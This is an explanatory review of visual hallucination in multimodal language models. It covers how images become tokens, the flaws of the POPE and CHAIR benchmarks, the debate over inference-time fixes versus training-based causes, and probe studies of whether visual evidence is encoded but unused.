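# Can visual hallucination in multimodal language models be fixed after training, or must the architecture and training change?

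## How a vision-language model reads an image, and how its hallucinations are counted

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. Given a picture and a question, it writes an answer in prose. People now use VLMs on medical scans, documents and street scenes. A visual hallucination is a statement in the answer that the image does not support. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) opens with a typical case, in which a picture shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder and the model answers that the bird is a parrot, as it usually is when pirates appear in text. The answer is fluent and plausible, so a reader who hasn't looked at the picture can't tell from the wording that it is wrong.

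Researchers disagree about where to fix visual hallucination. Some hold that the error comes from how developers build and train the models, so anything added to a finished model at best hides it. Others report large gains from such additions, which include drawing a box on the image, changing the rule for choosing words, and checking the answer with a second program. The disagreement is partly about whether those gains are real. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) audited contrastive decoding, a popular family of these methods, in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They concluded that its benchmark improvements came from a change in decoding behaviour and had little to do with hallucination. Judging a claim like that requires knowing how the model gets from pixels to words and what the benchmarks count.

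### From pixels to words

Most VLMs have three parts that run in sequence. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projector maps those vectors into the language model's input space, and the language model, also called the decoder, writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023, appears often in this literature. When it is given the pirate picture, software first shrinks the picture to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces one vector for each of the 576 patches. The projector, a small neural network, converts each of these into a vector of the size the decoder uses for words. The decoder then receives a single sequence containing the 576 image tokens and the ten or so tokens of the question "What is on the pirate's shoulder?"

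Token counts vary widely between models. LLaVA-NeXT cuts a picture into several crops and encodes each, which produced a median of 2,928 tokens per picture in Vankadaru and DuTell's tests. Gemma-3 pools its image vectors down to 256. Some models use a different design. Llama-3.2-Vision puts no image tokens in the sequence, and some of its decoder layers access the image vectors separately. Fuyu-8B has no vision encoder and feeds raw patches through one linear projection.

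The shrinking step can remove important detail. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred full-size pictures, the blur had little effect on models with a fixed input of 336 or 224 pixels, because resizing removed most of the difference between the sharp and blurred versions. The same range of blur had a clear effect when applied after resizing. A distant road sign can be lost in the same way before the encoder runs.

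At each step the decoder produces one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For a current open model the vocabulary is large: Qwen, the Alibaba model family, lists 248,320 entries on the card of its Qwen3.8-27B. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. Suppose only three candidates matter for the pirate's bird, with logits of 5 for "eagle", 4 for "parrot" and 3 for "bird". Softmax gives them 67%, 24% and 9%.

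The software then has to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so it outputs "eagle" every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it outputs "parrot" about one time in four, even though the model's best guess was right. The temperature setting divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "parrot" falls to 12%, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set that reaches a given total probability. For direct answers, Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.7 with both top-k and top-p on, so ordinary use of a current model involves some randomness.

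Any proposed fix that narrows sampling towards greedy decoding will therefore lower the hallucination count in a case like this one, even if the model reads the image no better. But if "parrot" had the highest logit, greedy decoding would produce the mistake every time.

The logits depend on the image, the question, the text the decoder has already written, and the decoder's language prior. The prior is the set of probabilities the decoder would assign to the next token from the text alone. In the pirate case, the image raises the logit for "eagle" and the prior raises the logit for "parrot", so the answer depends on which effect is larger. Once the decoder writes "parrot", that word becomes part of the input for the next token and makes a mention of green feathers more likely.

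Developers train such a model in stages. They first pretrain the vision encoder on a very large number of images, usually paired with captions. In the alignment stage, as *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it, developers freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the part between them, on image–text pairs from the web. In instruction tuning, they then train the model on examples that each combine an image, an instruction and a good response. Many developers finish with preference training or reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or an automatic scorer rate highly.

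There is at least one small piece of evidence on whether the later training stages help a model follow the image rather than its prior. Vankadaru and DuTell tested four successive checkpoints of the open model InternVL3.5-8B on odd pictures like the pirate, counting only pictures where the model would give the expected answer if it had no image. The later stages did not improve this model's results on this test. It answered according to the image on 76.0% of the pictures after pretraining, and on 73.9%, 74.6% and 75.2% after the stages that followed.

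### Kinds of error

Bai and colleagues sort visual hallucinations into three types. In an object error, the model names something that is not in the image or puts an object in the wrong category, as with the parrot. In an attribute error, it identifies the object correctly but gets a property wrong, such as calling the eagle white. In a relation error, it gets the objects and their properties right but their arrangement wrong, such as placing the eagle on the pirate's hat.

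Researchers classify counting errors differently. Bai and colleagues treat the number in "two eagles" as an attribute. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), an entry in a shared task on detecting hallucinated phrases, has separate annotation labels for miscounting and misread text. A separate category for miscounting seems better, since a model can recognise every object and still get the number wrong, and a remedy for recognition errors may not fix counting errors, or the reverse.

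Omissions get little attention. A description that leaves out the eagle contains no hallucination, and Bai and colleagues note that human judges mind a missing object less than a false one. That preference is reasonable for users, but it lets a model improve its score by mentioning less.

Most of the research is on object errors, but errors about attributes and relations are more common. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests existence, attributes and relations with separate questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated on 9.5% of the existence questions, 27.8% of the attribute questions and 27.0% of the relation questions. Its successor, Qwen3-VL-8B, did worse on all three, at 14.0%, 28.6% and 30.0%. A method that removed every false object would therefore leave most of these hallucinations in place.

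### Counting with POPE

Two measures dominate the field, and both rest on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked 80 types of object.

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) tests models with yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" It has three versions, each with six questions about each of 500 images, for a total of 9,000 questions, according to *ESC* (2026). The object is present in half of the questions. The versions differ in how they choose the absent objects. The random version draws them from anywhere in COCO, and the popular version uses the most frequent COCO objects that are not in the image. The adversarial version uses objects that usually appear alongside those in the image. In an example from *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026), the question about a snowboarding scene is whether it contains skis.

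Write TP for correct "yes" answers, FP for false ones, TN for correct "no" answers and FN for wrong ones. Then:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Only FP counts hallucinations. FN counts objects that the model missed. Accuracy and F1 mix the two, and this is the measure's main weakness. Consider an invented model that answers 100 balanced questions, before and after a fix that merely makes it readier to answer "yes":

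| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" | 35 | 45 |
| Wrong "no" | 15 | 5 |
| Correct "no" | 47 | 42 |
| False "yes" | 3 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 87% |
| F1 | 80% | 87% |

Accuracy rises five points and F1 about eight, even though the model now hallucinates more than twice as often. The fall in precision from 92% to 85% would reveal the problem, but headline results tend to be accuracy and F1. In practice, one of the decoding methods that Bendre and colleagues examined pushed the model's "yes" answers further towards "yes", on average, whether or not the object was there. Bai and colleagues report that many models lean towards "yes" because their instruction data contain few questions whose right answer is "no". Pushing all of such a model's answers towards "no" can also raise accuracy, even though the model reads the image no better.

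Evaluators also differ in how they read off the model's answer. Some let the model write a sentence and search it for "yes" or "no"; others compare the logits of particular "yes" and "no" tokens, and a vocabulary can hold several of each, with and without a capital. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* distinguishes four such methods and reports that its audit could not verify which one any of the published baselines it surveyed had used, so differences of a point or two between papers mean little.

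Finally, POPE has become easy. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) compares it with questions that build on a false spatial premise about the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 88.8% on POPE and 58.1% on the false-premise questions. Qwen3-VL-32B, which is four times larger, scores 89.1% and 58.1%. Vankadaru and DuTell cite earlier work in which a model could still answer POPE after researchers had removed three quarters of its image tokens. A high POPE score shows little more than that a model can tell whether an object, such as a dog, is in a photograph.

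### Counting with CHAIR

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) works on free descriptions. A program picks out the objects that a caption names and compares them with the objects annotated in the image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives the two versions as:

- CHAIR-I = named objects that are absent / all named objects
- CHAIR-S = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

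Suppose a model writes two captions. The first names a person, a bird and a boat, but the image contains no boat. The second names a dog and a bench, both of which are in the image. One of the five named objects is absent, so CHAIR-I is 20%. One of the two captions names an absent object, so CHAIR-S is 50%. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

If the first caption stopped after the bird, both scores would drop to zero, though the model would have learned nothing. Real captions behave in much the same way. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) points out that hallucinated objects tend to come later in a caption than real ones. Shortening descriptions therefore improves the CHAIR score by itself, so a fair comparison has to hold length roughly constant or report how many real objects the captions still cover.

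Hsu and colleagues found a second flaw, which is that CHAIR counts every mention of an object as a claim that the object is present. "A bench for people to sit on" and "no people are visible" both mention people without asserting that any are there. CHAIR counted 46% to 54% of such mentions as hallucinations, depending on the model. It also missed real errors. It flagged 92% of the hallucinated mentions in captions from LLaVA-1.5 but only 64% to 74% of those from four newer models. The newer models hedge and qualify more, so CHAIR works less well for them than it did for the models of 2023.

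CHAIR is also limited to a list of 80 object types, which doesn't include lamp posts or crowns. COCO has a single category for all birds, so both of the field's standard tests miss the hallucination that opened this section, in which a caption turns the pirate's eagle into a parrot. CHAIR records no error because the caption names a bird and the image contains one. A POPE question would be whether there is a bird in the image, and "yes" would be correct.

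### Three places to act without retraining

An inference-time fix does not change the trained weights. It can change the image before the model runs, change how the model computes or chooses tokens while it runs, or change the finished answer afterwards.

Visual markers, such as a red circle around the thing on the pirate's shoulder, belong to the first group. Contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores of a deliberately degraded run from those of the normal one, belongs to the second. *RelCheck* (2026), an example of the third, uses a separate object detector and a model of spatial relations to correct what the VLM has written.

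A marker changes the pixels, and therefore the encoder's vectors, the projected tokens and the logits. A new rule for choosing tokens has to work with whatever the encoder produced, and a checker that rewrites the answer needs its own way of examining the image. People in this debate often call all three "post-processing" because they come after training, but the label is misleading for markers. Surveys also blur this difference. *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) divides methods by whether they need training, which puts VTPrompt, a visual prompting method, in the same group as Woodpecker, which corrects finished answers. That division is useful for someone with no budget for training, but much less useful for finding what causes hallucination, because a method that works by changing the image points to a different fault from one that works by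 editing the text.

### How often current models hallucinate

The hallucination rate depends heavily on the pictures. Hsu and colleagues found that 28.2% of the objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions of ordinary COCO photographs were absent from the image. For four newer open models of three to eight billion parameters, the figure was between 5.7% and 8.9%. Harder questions produce much higher figures. *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) put 1,500 questions, half of them about AI-generated images, to six small open models and marked every hallucinated word. At least one such word appeared in 71.3% of LLaVA-1.5's answers and in 41.7% of those from GLM-4.6V-Flash, the best of the six.

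Vankadaru and DuTell provide the most recent numbers for the strongest commercial models. In November 2026 they tested three of them on the same kind of picture as the pirate. Gemini 4 Argon gave the answer the image supports on 95.1% of the pictures, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 92.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol on 90.1%. The eleven open models in their main comparison ranged from 64% to 82%. So on pictures chosen to provoke this error, a frontier model follows its expectation against the image in roughly one case in twenty to one in ten. The real error rate may be somewhat higher, because the scoring dropped the 10% to 12% of replies that matched neither answer. Heavy blur reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's score to 76.1%, which suggests that the model still has the expectation and relies on it when the image is poor.

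These models score far worse on questions selected for difficulty. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used generated pictures, such as a chair with five legs or a furry ceramic mug, and kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had already got wrong. Six frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, averaged between 17.8% and 31.3% correct. Because the questions were selected this way, the results show that such failures exist and are easy to find, but not how common they are. Models also struggle with several pictures at once. On the *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), the best of 29 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 64.4%, though it is now well behind the frontier.

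In a study covered by The Decoder, a technology news site, researchers asked 200 visual questions without attaching an image. Models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases, relying on the language prior alone.

Newer models do not always hallucinate less. Zhou and colleagues measured higher hallucination rates for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and suspect that longer reasoning leaves more room for unsupported claims. Their test covers false facts and misleading instructions as well as images, so the rates only partly reflect visual hallucination.

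Most experiments on fixes do not test models of this class. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (November 2026) reports its POPE and CHAIR gains on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023. *RelCheck*, from September, uses the first LLaVA. One practical reason is that many methods need the logits of every token or the vectors inside the network, which commercial interfaces rarely provide. Vankadaru and DuTell could not even set the temperature for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Old models also leave more room for improvement. A method that halves the false objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions removes about fourteen in every hundred, which is more than the newer open models produce in total. Most of these papers leave open whether such a method would do anything for those newer models.

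## The argument that the cause lies in architecture and training

Some researchers doubt that an inference-time fix can do much for any model, old or new. Their argument has three steps:

1. Visual hallucinations come from properties that developers fix when they build and train a model, and that its weights then carry.
2. An inference-time fix leaves the weights alone.
3. So an inference-time fix cannot remove the cause, and at best it hides the errors.

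An early version of this argument appears in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Image-Grounded Guidance*, by Zhao, Deng and colleagues. They objected that programs which correct a finished caption can introduce new errors, because they leave the root cause in place and "just overwrite the generated response". They also criticised fine-tuning, which in their view only supplies more data and can overfit the model to one dataset. But their own method, MARINE, is also an inference-time fix. It passes the decoder a list of objects found by a separate detector, and they present it as a treatment of root causes. Their objection was to rewriting answers, and it doesn't extend to "post-processing" in the broad sense now used in this debate.

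Bendre and colleagues end their audit of contrastive decoding by calling for work on the root cause. They blame a design in which the image enters only at the input and a text-trained decoder handles all later processing. They don't reject all inference-time methods, but ask researchers to test them against greedy decoding and random noise before believing the gains. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, come closest to the full argument. They derive one kind of unsupported answer from the training loss, and say that existing remedies detect it at inference time without removing it.

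### Causes in the architecture

Many open VLMs use a vision encoder from the CLIP family, which learns by matching images to their captions. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" rarely records which way the dog is facing, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to record it. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tests this weakness with "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images to which CLIP gives similar vectors and DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions, gives different ones. Each pair comes with questions about the visible difference, and a model gets credit only if it is right about both images. Every model tested, including GPT-4V, struggled. Those models are long out of date, but the mechanism is general. If two images reach the decoder as nearly the same vectors, it will tend to give the same answer for both when asked about the difference, and one of those answers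 will be wrong.

Another proposed cause is that the decoder is too strong relative to the rest of the model. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Socratic Questioning* that the decoder has strong priors from massive pretraining, while the visual part loses information as it extracts features. In their own model, which follows LLaVA's design, the projector learned from 595,000 image–text pairs, a second stage used another 666,000 examples, and the vision encoder stayed frozen throughout. The decoder, by contrast, had already learned from far more text.

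The imbalance may grow as the model writes. When LLaVA-1.5 starts to answer a ten-token question, its 576 image tokens make up 98% of the sequence, but after 500 tokens of answer they make up 53%. At each layer the decoder spreads its attention, a set of weights that add up to one, over the whole sequence, and Hu and colleagues say that more and more of it goes to the text already written. The decoder can still attend to the image tokens at every step, so their shrinking share makes neglect of the image easier but not inevitable.

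In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) looked for this neglect in LLaVA-1.5. They had the model caption a picture, then ran the same caption through it without the picture and compared the two sets of probabilities at every token. The probabilities barely changed for a substantial portion of the tokens. The first tokens of a sentence depended more on the picture, and later ones seemed to follow from the preceding text. This is an illustration from a single picture, and part of the effect is harmless, because any good model gives a high probability to "of" after "sitting on top", whatever the picture shows.

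In a second, more telling experiment, they collected 500 image descriptions from LLaVA-1.5, extracted the objects, and asked the same model whether each object was in the picture. In about 10% of cases, it answered "no" about an object it had just named. Those answers mostly matched the results of separate object detectors. So for some hallucinated objects, the model could extract enough from the picture to answer correctly when asked directly, and the fault lay in how it wrote the description.

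If placing the image in the token sequence were the main problem, Llama-3.2-Vision, which keeps the image out of the sequence, should hallucinate less. Ahmed and colleagues gave it and nine other models questions paired with a blank or wrong picture. It answered as if the picture supported the question in 70.6% of cases, and the others ranged from 45.0% to 88.2%. This is only a partial test, because answering about a blank picture is a different error from describing a boat that isn't in a real one. Still, a failure that appears in both designs probably comes from something they share, such as the text-trained decoder or the training objective.

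### Causes in the training

Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For an image V, a question Q and an answer A, that loss is the average of −log p(A | Q, V), so it is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model that reads the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference between their losses is

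H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

Suppose that 95 in 100 training pictures of a pirate with a bird show a parrot and the other five show an eagle. A model that ignores the picture and always gives "parrot" a probability of 95% has a loss only 0.29 bits per question higher than a model that reads every picture perfectly. If half the birds were eagles, the difference would be one bit. Reading the picture lowers the loss in both cases, but only slightly when the text nearly determines the answer, and the decoder starts out good at using text. The result concerns the lowest achievable loss, so it shows that ignoring the picture can be almost as good as reading it, but not that training produces a model that does so.

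Ahmed and colleagues add that ordinary training data never pair a question with a blank or unrelated picture, so the loss does not determine how the model responds to one. They suggest that it answers as if it had been shown whatever picture the question makes likely. To test the effect of ordinary training, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with their correct pictures. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but it also gave unsupported answers for 96.4% of blank or wrong pictures, up from 44.7%. This is unusually direct evidence that training is a cause, because the failure became much more common when the researchers added more of the suspected cause.

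The content of the training data also contributes to hallucination. Guo and colleagues note that web photographs often show cars and roads together. A model trained on them learns to predict a car wherever there is a road, which lowers the loss on most pictures but leads the model to report a car when the road is empty. Guo and colleagues also point to captions that developers generate with other models to enlarge their datasets. Some false statements remain in these captions after cleaning, and the new model learns them.

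Hu and colleagues provide an example, although they aimed to reduce hallucination. They asked GPT-4V to describe single video frames in up to 1,000 words, including insights into the person's intentions and how the situation might change, which a still picture cannot establish. They acknowledge that the descriptions contain some hallucinations, but they still trained on them, alongside shorter summaries. They report that their method as a whole improved the model's hallucination score by 31.2%, so flawed captions need not cancel the benefit of a training method, even though they give the model practice at stating things the image doesn't show.

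Benchmarks add a further incentive to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three, more than 75%. Developers choose and tune models using benchmarks that mostly don't penalize wrong answers. The same reasoning applies to POPE, where a model that cannot tell whether a distant shape is a dog gains nothing by saying so.

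Kalai and colleagues also prove that pretraining produces errors even from error-free data. For arbitrary facts, they show that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This part of the theory transfers poorly to pictures because the answer is visible in the image, as with the eagle, whereas a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from the question.

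Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, discuss an old type of language model that predicted each word from the previous two. It had to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Because it could use only the words "out of" in both cases, it had to be wrong at least half the time. The same limit applies to a VLM whose encoder gives identical vectors to two pictures with different answers, because the model can't tell them apart.

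### Why longer answers contain more errors

Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description, and a common explanation is that errors accumulate as the text grows. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length itself is responsible, using 500 COCO images and three models from 2023 (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4). They measured each object's position as a fraction of the answer's length, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

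Zheng and colleagues then changed the context in two ways. In one test they cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area, and updated the annotations to match. In the other they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked the model to describe other details. Hallucinations appeared earlier in the answer in both tests, and adding more descriptive sentences to the prompt moved them earlier still. They conclude that length itself is not the cause. In their account, the model has to stay consistent with what it has written, avoid repetition and produce a complete-looking answer, and when it runs out of things it can recognise, it describes things that are not there.

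The cropping test is better evidence for this than the test that adds sentences to the prompt. Added sentences give the model more text before it starts its answer, so the theory that text gradually crowds out the image predicts the same result. Cropping leaves less in the picture to describe without adding text, and LLaVA-1.5 still receives 576 image tokens. However, cropping can also cut objects in half and make them harder to recognise, so the test isn't conclusive.

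Zheng and colleagues also gave the models five different prompts for each image. On average, only about 30% of the hallucinated mentions were of objects that a model named under just one prompt. Random errors would vary more, so the repetition suggests that each model makes stable errors specific to each image, as one would expect if the cause lay in the weights.

Sun and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 tends to open with "This image features" and to begin a later paragraph with a phrase like "In addition to". They trace the pattern to instruction tuning, which fits this account. If the picture is simple, there may be nothing left to describe by then, so the model may add details that aren't there. The pattern is in the weights, but the request triggers it. A user who asks the same model for one sentence would avoid many of these errors but also lose some true details.

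### Answering without the image

If training teaches models to rely on text, they should be able to answer many visual questions without the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 200 questions without pictures described earlier, tested this on six established benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, four frontier models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with figures, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with the images and about 48% without them.

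These ratios include lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans, so random guessing would score about 50%, which is 62.5% of the accuracy of a model that normally scores 80%. But luck doesn't explain everything. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter text-only model on a large set of chest X-ray questions, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the frontier models they compared, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model trained on these questions can evidently infer many answers from the wording alone. That is a serious fault in the benchmark, but it doesn't show that a model would ignore the X-ray if it had one.

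In other tests, the effect of removing the image depends heavily on the questions. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models answering 960 questions scored 57% to 94% with the image and 49% to 60% without it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that removing the images lowered scores by up to 60 percentage points on some tasks and barely changed them on others. Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout. The difference can also be small because models fail either way, as on one task where all three models scored zero with and without the images.

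Two studies found that accuracy falls sharply without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions worded to remove textual clues. Six open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic versions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) put 300 yes/no questions to several models. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 94% to 50%, the level of chance, because it answered "no" every time without an image. It therefore claimed no false objects, whereas Asadi and colleagues observed models confidently inventing content. With the pictures partly blacked out, LLaVA still scored 88% or 78%, depending on how much was missing.

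So the text is enough to answer some questions and useless for others, and multiple-choice options and long medical case descriptions probably reveal more about the answer than a short open question does. None of this shows what a model does when it has the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers with and without the image to label the ones that may rest on text alone, but treats the label as a proxy, because a model can give the same answer both times and still have used the image when it had it. The odd pictures in Vankadaru and DuTell's test, such as the pirate with the eagle, are better evidence because the text and the image call for different answers. The strongest models gave the answer that matched the image more than nine times in ten.

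### The step that needs evidence

An inference-time fix leaves the weights unchanged by definition, and hallucinations come mostly from the weights, though not entirely. When Bendre and colleagues switched from sampling to greedy decoding, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 57.4% to 50.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 31.2% to 22.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The extra errors under sampling came from the random choice of tokens. Most of the errors remained under greedy decoding, so this result corrects the argument but does not refute it.

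The argument's conclusion is ambiguous. If "cannot remove the cause" means only that the weights stay the same, it is true but has no practical consequence. If it means that the model will go on hallucinating about as much as before, it depends on the further premise that nothing done to the image, the choice of tokens or the finished answer can offset the effect of the weights. That premise needs evidence, because an effect can sometimes be offset without removing its cause, as when glasses correct short sight without changing the eye.

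Several of the researchers who locate the cause in training have evidence against that premise. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple check on factual text questions, without changing the model's weights. The model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Their scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the earlier paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

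Asadi and colleagues suspect that joint training on images and text leads models to take shortcuts that often bypass the image. Yet they report that an outside program stopped a system for heart images from describing images that were absent. The program compares each model's answers with those it gives when the question is altered or no image is supplied, and looks for answers that don't change. The system's rate of describing absent images fell to zero and its diagnostic accuracy held up, although the models inside it still had the fault. Absent images are easy to check for because the program can always produce a version without an image for comparison, but it has no such ready-made comparison for a single false object in a real photograph.

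Ahmed and colleagues compared training with outside checks. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline when the picture is blank or wrong. Separately, they left the model unchanged and used SigLIP, an image–text matching model, to block answers when the picture did not seem to fit the question. Both approaches cut unsupported answers on such pictures to 6.0%. The original model answered 55.2% of valid questions correctly, compared with 45.4% after fine-tuning and 38.4% with the SigLIP check, which can only discard answers. Training also did better on most of the other models when both methods wrongly declined the same share of questions. Since the outside check could also stop unsupported answers, the case for training here rests on how many correct answers it preserves.

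More training also may not cure hallucination, even if training causes it. When Ahmed and colleagues taught the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid pictures, without showing it any blank or wrong ones, it still gave unsupported answers for 77.3% of blank or wrong pictures. Their full method, which included such pictures in training, made no measurable difference on HallusionBench, a separate hallucination benchmark, where accuracy went from 56.2% to 56.7%. The model had learned to notice a missing or wrong picture, but it apparently got no better at reading a correct one.

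The missing premise does hold in one case, when the encoder turns two different pictures into the same vectors. The decoder's scores are then identical, so no rule for choosing tokens can tell the pictures apart. Contrastive decoding and similar methods cannot help unless they bring in new visual information. A crop or a marker might help, since it changes the pixels and so the vectors, and so might an outside detector, which has its own encoder. But if the vectors differ and the decoder fails to use the difference, changing only the decoding could in principle be enough.

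## Whether the visual evidence is missing or unused

Suppose a user shows a model a red traffic light and the model answers that the light is green. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to separate two explanations. In a representation failure, the vectors that reach the decoder don't contain the evidence that the light is red. In a utilization failure, they do, but the decoder still answers "green". The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but a change in the decoding or the attention can recover the evidence only if the failure is one of utilization.

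### What reprocessing can recover

The limit that identical vectors place on a decoder has a more general form. Let Y be the correct answer, Z the encoder's vectors and A the model's answer. If A depends on the image only through Z, then for a given question Q

I(Y; A | Q) ≤ I(Y; Z | Q)

where I is again the information that one quantity carries about another. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. No calculation on Z can add information about the picture that Z lacks, whether it reweights the attention, subtracts the scores of a text-only run or asks the model to reconsider its answer.

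For example, suppose a model must identify the bird in 100 pictures of pirates, half with an eagle and half with a parrot. The encoder produces distinguishable vectors for 80 of the pictures and identical vectors for the other 20, which are ten of each kind. The best possible decoder gets the 80 right and can only guess on the rest, so it scores 90. A model that scores 70 makes 30 errors. Perfect decoding would remove 20 of those errors and leave ten.

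Overcoming this limit requires new visual information, which can come from a crop made before the software shrinks the picture, a separate object detector or a better encoder. How much these methods can achieve beyond a change in decoding depends on what share of a model's errors come from missing rather than unused visual evidence.

### Estimating how much evidence goes unused

Veikherman and colleagues estimated this division for two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used about 6,000 photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset in which annotators outlined objects and recorded their properties. The models had to choose an object's colour from 11 options, its material from 15 or its shape from five. LLaVA got 39.2% of the questions wrong.

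The next step was to find out, for each error, whether the right answer was present in the model's internal vectors. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the vectors of a model whose weights they leave alone. The probe in this study, VELens, works as follows:

1. It takes the vectors at the image positions inside the object's outline, at every layer of the decoder. The image tokens come before the question in the sequence, so these vectors can't depend on what the user asks.
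2. It multiplies each vector by the matrix that the decoder normally uses at its last layer to score the next word. This gives every word in the vocabulary a rank at every image position.
3. It computes the share of rival values that rank below the correct one. If "red" outranks nine of the ten other colours, the score is 0.9.
4. It averages the scores over the object, which leaves one number per layer, and a logistic regression turns those numbers into a yes or no.

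A second probe tests whether the model has located the object. Its best version measured how strongly the object's name in the question attends to the correct region of the image. VELens counts the evidence as present only if both probes find it. In tests against the annotations, the combined probes separated true attributes from false ones with an ROC-AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

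The probes found the evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Taken at face value, these are the shares of errors that are utilization failures, in which the model has the visual evidence but doesn't use it.

Probes make mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived bounds. Let μ be the true share of utilization failures among the errors, d the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing, and t the chance that it finds nothing when there is truly nothing to find. Errors without evidence contribute t(1 − μ) to d, and any evidence that the probe misses can only add to it. Therefore

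d ≥ t(1 − μ), and so μ ≥ 1 − d/t.

Nobody can measure t directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence, so the researchers estimated bounds. For the lower bound, they added enough noise to damage the object visibly while leaving it recognisable, and recorded how often the probe then failed to detect it. They assumed that t is at least this high, which gives lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. For the upper bound, they blurred everything except the object, but this barely changed the probe's detection rate, so the bound rules out few values of t.

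The inequality also shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption. For LLaVA, d is 15.6%, so utilization failures remain the majority as long as t is above about 31%. This holds even if the probe wrongly reports evidence in two thirds of the cases that have none. For Qwen, d is 30.0% and t has to be above 60%, so the conclusion requires a fairly accurate probe.

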